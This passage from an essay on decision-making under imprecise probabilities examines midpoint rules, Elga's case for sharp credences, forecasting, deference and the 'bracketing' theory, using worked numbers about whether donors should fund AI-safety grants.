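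Rules based on midpoints can reverse their ranking of two projects when the same background event is added to both. Suppose the projects' values on four members are 1, −1, −1, −1 and 0, 0, 0, −2. The midpoints of their ranges are 0 and −1, which favours the first project. Adding a background event worth −1, −1, 1, 1 changes the totals to 0, −2, 0, 0 and −1, −1, 1, −1. The midpoints are now −1 and 0, which favours the second project, although the difference between the projects on each member hasn't changed. Vinding thinks such a reversal may be reasonable because the background changes what each project can be expected to lead to overall. One of the competition's judges considered it a serious defect and, according to Aldred and Tremlett, would rather explore the midpoint of the differences. A donor who works with *d* − *s* on each member is already doing this, although the judge warned that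 the rule can rank options in a circle.

### Should the probabilities be sharp?

None of these rules would be needed if a rational person always had a single probability function. One reader of DiGiovanni's summary was unconcerned by his argument for this reason, and cited the philosopher Adam Elga's 2010 article *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp*.

Elga argues that a rational person must have exact probabilities, even when the evidence doesn't seem to support any particular number. In his example, a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag, and you have to judge how likely the next object is to be toothpaste. Elga then considers two bets on some hypothesis. Bet A loses $10 if the hypothesis is true and wins $15 if it is false, while bet B wins $15 if it is true and loses $10 if it is false. Anyone who takes both wins $5 whatever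 happens.

Suppose someone's credence in the hypothesis runs from 10% to 80%, and she is offered the two bets one right after the other. Bet A has an expected value between −$5 and +$12.50, and bet B between −$7.50 and +$10. Under the unanimity rule, she may refuse each bet in turn and so give up a guaranteed $5. A person with a sharp credence who follows expected value never refuses both, because bet A is worth taking at any credence below 60% and bet B at any credence above 40%.

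Donors can make the same mistake. In the earlier example, the technical project lowered the risk by 4 in a million on one distribution and raised it by 2 in a million on the other, and the policy project had the same effects with the distributions swapped. Neither project is better than doing nothing, so a donor who considers them separately may refuse both. But if their effects simply add up, funding both lowers the risk by 2 in a million on either distribution.

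A natural reply is that she should judge whole plans. On every member, refusing both bets is worse than taking both, so the unanimity rule already forbids refusing both as a plan. Elga asks why she should treat the second bet differently from someone who was never offered the first. DiGiovanni responds to a related argument, in which a person who can't rank her options accepts a series of trades that is certain to leave her worse off. He rejects its assumption that only the choices still ahead can matter, and he cites Bradley and Steele, who argued against Elga in 2014 that people with vague probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions.

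This reply seems good enough for a donor with several grants to consider. It also gives her a way to respond to vagueness, which is to look for grants whose harms fall on different members and fund them together. Elga's argument, if it works, shows that she should have a number but not which number. Two donors with the same evidence could value the same grant at +20 and −3 and both meet his requirement.

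Defenders of imprecision object to that freedom. In *Bracketing Cluelessness*, Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025) argue that exact probabilities for far-reaching consequences are arbitrary and go beyond the evidence. They quote the logician George Boole, who wrote in 1854 that it would be "unphilosophical" to give the strength of an expectation a numerical standard.

### Acting on an estimate that may change

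Lewis thinks a donor can be deeply unsure and still use a single probability. In December 2017 he forecast whether another member state would schedule a referendum on leaving the European Union or the euro by the end of 2018. He knew little about politics in the 27 countries and did no research, but guessed 10%. No country scheduled one, and his error score was 0.02, whereas a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.5. Someone whose credence ranged from 5% to 60% could not have said whether to take an even-money bet against a referendum.

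One good guess proves little by itself, but it is an instance of the forecasting record that Lewis relies on against DiGiovanni.

Lewis also worries that a representor may be unable to learn. Suppose each member gives a probability that grants of a certain kind lower the risk. One member starts at 10% and holds this opinion as firmly as if it rested on 1,000 studies. If 100 new studies all come out in favour, this member moves only to

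(100 + 100) ÷ (1,000 + 100) ≈ 18%

and still counts against the grants. The donor could drop such stubborn members, but Lewis calls it ad hoc to choose members by how easily evidence moves them. This is a real difficulty for the unanimity rule, because a donor who has included one stubborn member could collect good evidence for the rest of her career without ever being able to act on it.

In Lewis's approach, a fragile estimate affects how long to keep investigating. Suppose the donor's best estimate of *d* − *s* is +2 in a million, and a month of research would change it to +12 or −8 with equal probability. If she has to decide today, she should fund the grant, for an expected gain of 2 in a million. If she can wait, she can do the research and fund the grant only if the estimate rises to +12, for an expected gain of 6 in a million. The research is therefore worth up to 4 in a million, twice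 the expected gain from funding the grant today.

Under the unanimity rule, even the case for more research can fail. DiGiovanni describes someone who could study the problem and later take an action that is better than living an ordinary life. If she does no research, she will later do something that the rule can't rank against either that action or an ordinary life. She then has no reason to prefer the research, even if it requires no sacrifice and carries no risk.

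### Deferring to a better-informed self

Another objection is that incomparable options conflict with plausible principles about deference. One such principle is that you shouldn't prefer one option to another if you already know you won't prefer it once you learn more. DiGiovanni attributes this objection to Hare (2010) and to Tarsney and colleagues (2025).

The coin toss between the technical and policy projects violates this principle. Before the toss, the donor prefers tossing the coin to doing nothing, because the toss lowers the risk by 1 in a million on both distributions. After the toss, she has a single project that may help or harm, and she no longer prefers it to doing nothing. She knows in advance that this will happen whichever way the coin lands. It couldn't happen if she had a sharp probability function, because the average expected benefit of two projects can't be above zero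 unless at least one project's expected benefit is above zero.

Clifton, commenting on Thornley's essay, called this a kind of dynamic inconsistency and suggested that the donor add to her representor a probability function on which the coin tends to select whichever project does harm. The toss would be worth −2 on that function, so she would no longer prefer it. Thornley answered that no amount of reflection would lead her to believe that a fair coin was so closely tied to the effects of a grant. Clifton replied that the extra functions might describe how she chooses without describing what she believes. That would remove the inconsistency, but what she may do would then depend on combinations that her evidence excludes. If she did the same with *d* and *s*, she would lose the link that settled the 40% case.

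DiGiovanni answers more generally that principles of deference give us no information about the consequences of either option, so they can't justify preferring one to the other. It's true that a donor can't learn from such a principle whether *d* exceeds *s*. But the principle may still count against incomparability without favoring either option, by showing that something is wrong with a theory on which neither option is better and they aren't equally good.

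### Setting some effects aside

Kollin and colleagues offer a way to act without sharp probabilities. Under their theory, *bracketing*, people should set aside the beneficiaries for whom they can't say which option is better and choose based on what is better for the rest.

In one of their examples, a donor chooses between bednets and Make-A-Wish, a charity that grants wishes to critically ill children. The nets are worth 10 to a child who would otherwise catch malaria, and the wish is worth 1 to a sick child. Future generations lose 100 if the world runs out of resources and gain 50 if it doesn't. The chance of running out is 30% if she pays for the wish, but could be anywhere from 30% to 80% if she pays for the nets, for instance because the population may grow. The total expected value is then 6 for the wish and between −60 and 15 for the nets, so the unanimity rule favours neither. Under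 bracketing, she sets future generations aside, compares 10 with 1 and chooses the nets.

Kollin and colleagues consider two versions of the theory. The simpler one drops every individual for whom the comparison is unclear, but this can lead it to choose the option with the smaller total benefit. Suppose option *a* gives 1 to Ann and 10 to either Ben or Cara, while option *b* gives nothing to Ann and 20 to whichever of Ben and Cara would get nothing from *a*. The total is always 11 with *a* and 20 with *b*. But if the donor has no idea whether Ben or Cara would benefit from *a*, she can't say which option is better for either of them. She drops them both and chooses *a* because it is better for Ann. Kollin and colleagues therefore prefer the second version, which looks for the largest groups whose total is clearly better under one option. Here the largest such group is all three people, so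 this version chooses *b*.

Bracketing can also rank A above B, B above C, and C above A, because it sets aside different people in different comparisons. Kollin and colleagues reply that a person who applies bracketing to whole plans can avoid being led into a sure loss.

They expect bracketing to favour near-term causes because people usually know more about what helps those alive now. For long-term causes, they rely on Friederich's argument that attempts to prevent extinction may backfire.

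For AI safety, the result depends on whether the net effect is vague. Suppose we can spend $1 million on either bednets or the unlinked grant, and that the catastrophe would kill everyone. At $4,000 a life, the bednets save about 250 children. Among the eight billion people alive today, the grant could cause up to 40,000 deaths in expectation or prevent up to 480,000. Bracketing sets most of these people aside and bases the choice on the 250 children, which favors the bednets. For the linked grant, bracketing sets aside far fewer people. This grant prevents at least 24,000 deaths in expectation, so it beats the bednets even if we ignore future generations and the bednets have no effect on the catastrophe.

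### Keeping the benefit and dropping the harm

A defender of safety work can't use Kollin and colleagues' version of bracketing to keep the direct effect and set aside the vague side effects, because that version sorts effects by who receives them. The same people would die in a catastrophe whether a failed safeguard or a faster race caused it. For each of them, the donor has to ask whether *d* exceeds *s*, and if she can't tell, she sets aside the whole effect on that person, including the benefit.

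She could instead sort effects by the route by which they arise. Kollin and colleagues suggest that others might extend the theory beyond beneficiaries, for example to states or events. The verdict would then depend on how she divides the routes. Suppose that one side effect of the unlinked grant is faster AI development through better products, which adds between 1 and 3 in a million to the risk. The remaining side effects could do anything from adding 7 in a million to the risk to reducing it by 11 in a million. Combining the two gives the original range of −10 to +10.

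| How the donor groups the effects | What she sets aside | What is left | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The direct effect; all side effects | Side effects, −10 to +10 | A benefit of 5 to 50 | Fund |
| Better products; everything else | Everything else, −2 to +61 | A harm of 1 to 3 | Refuse |
| The grant as a whole | The whole grant, −5 to +60 | Nothing | None |

The grant is the same in every row. An entrant writing as Ameenah raises a similar objection in the EA Forum's collection of competition essays, arguing that a version of bracketing for moral theories needs a rule for dividing up those theories.

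The donor might answer that the direct effect is a natural unit because it is what she intends. But suppose an investor who also wants to avoid a catastrophe is considering paying for the same research to improve a company's products. If he groups the effects by his own intention, he gets the middle row of the table. Under bracketing, she should then fund the research and he should refuse, although the money would buy the same work and change the risk by the same amount.
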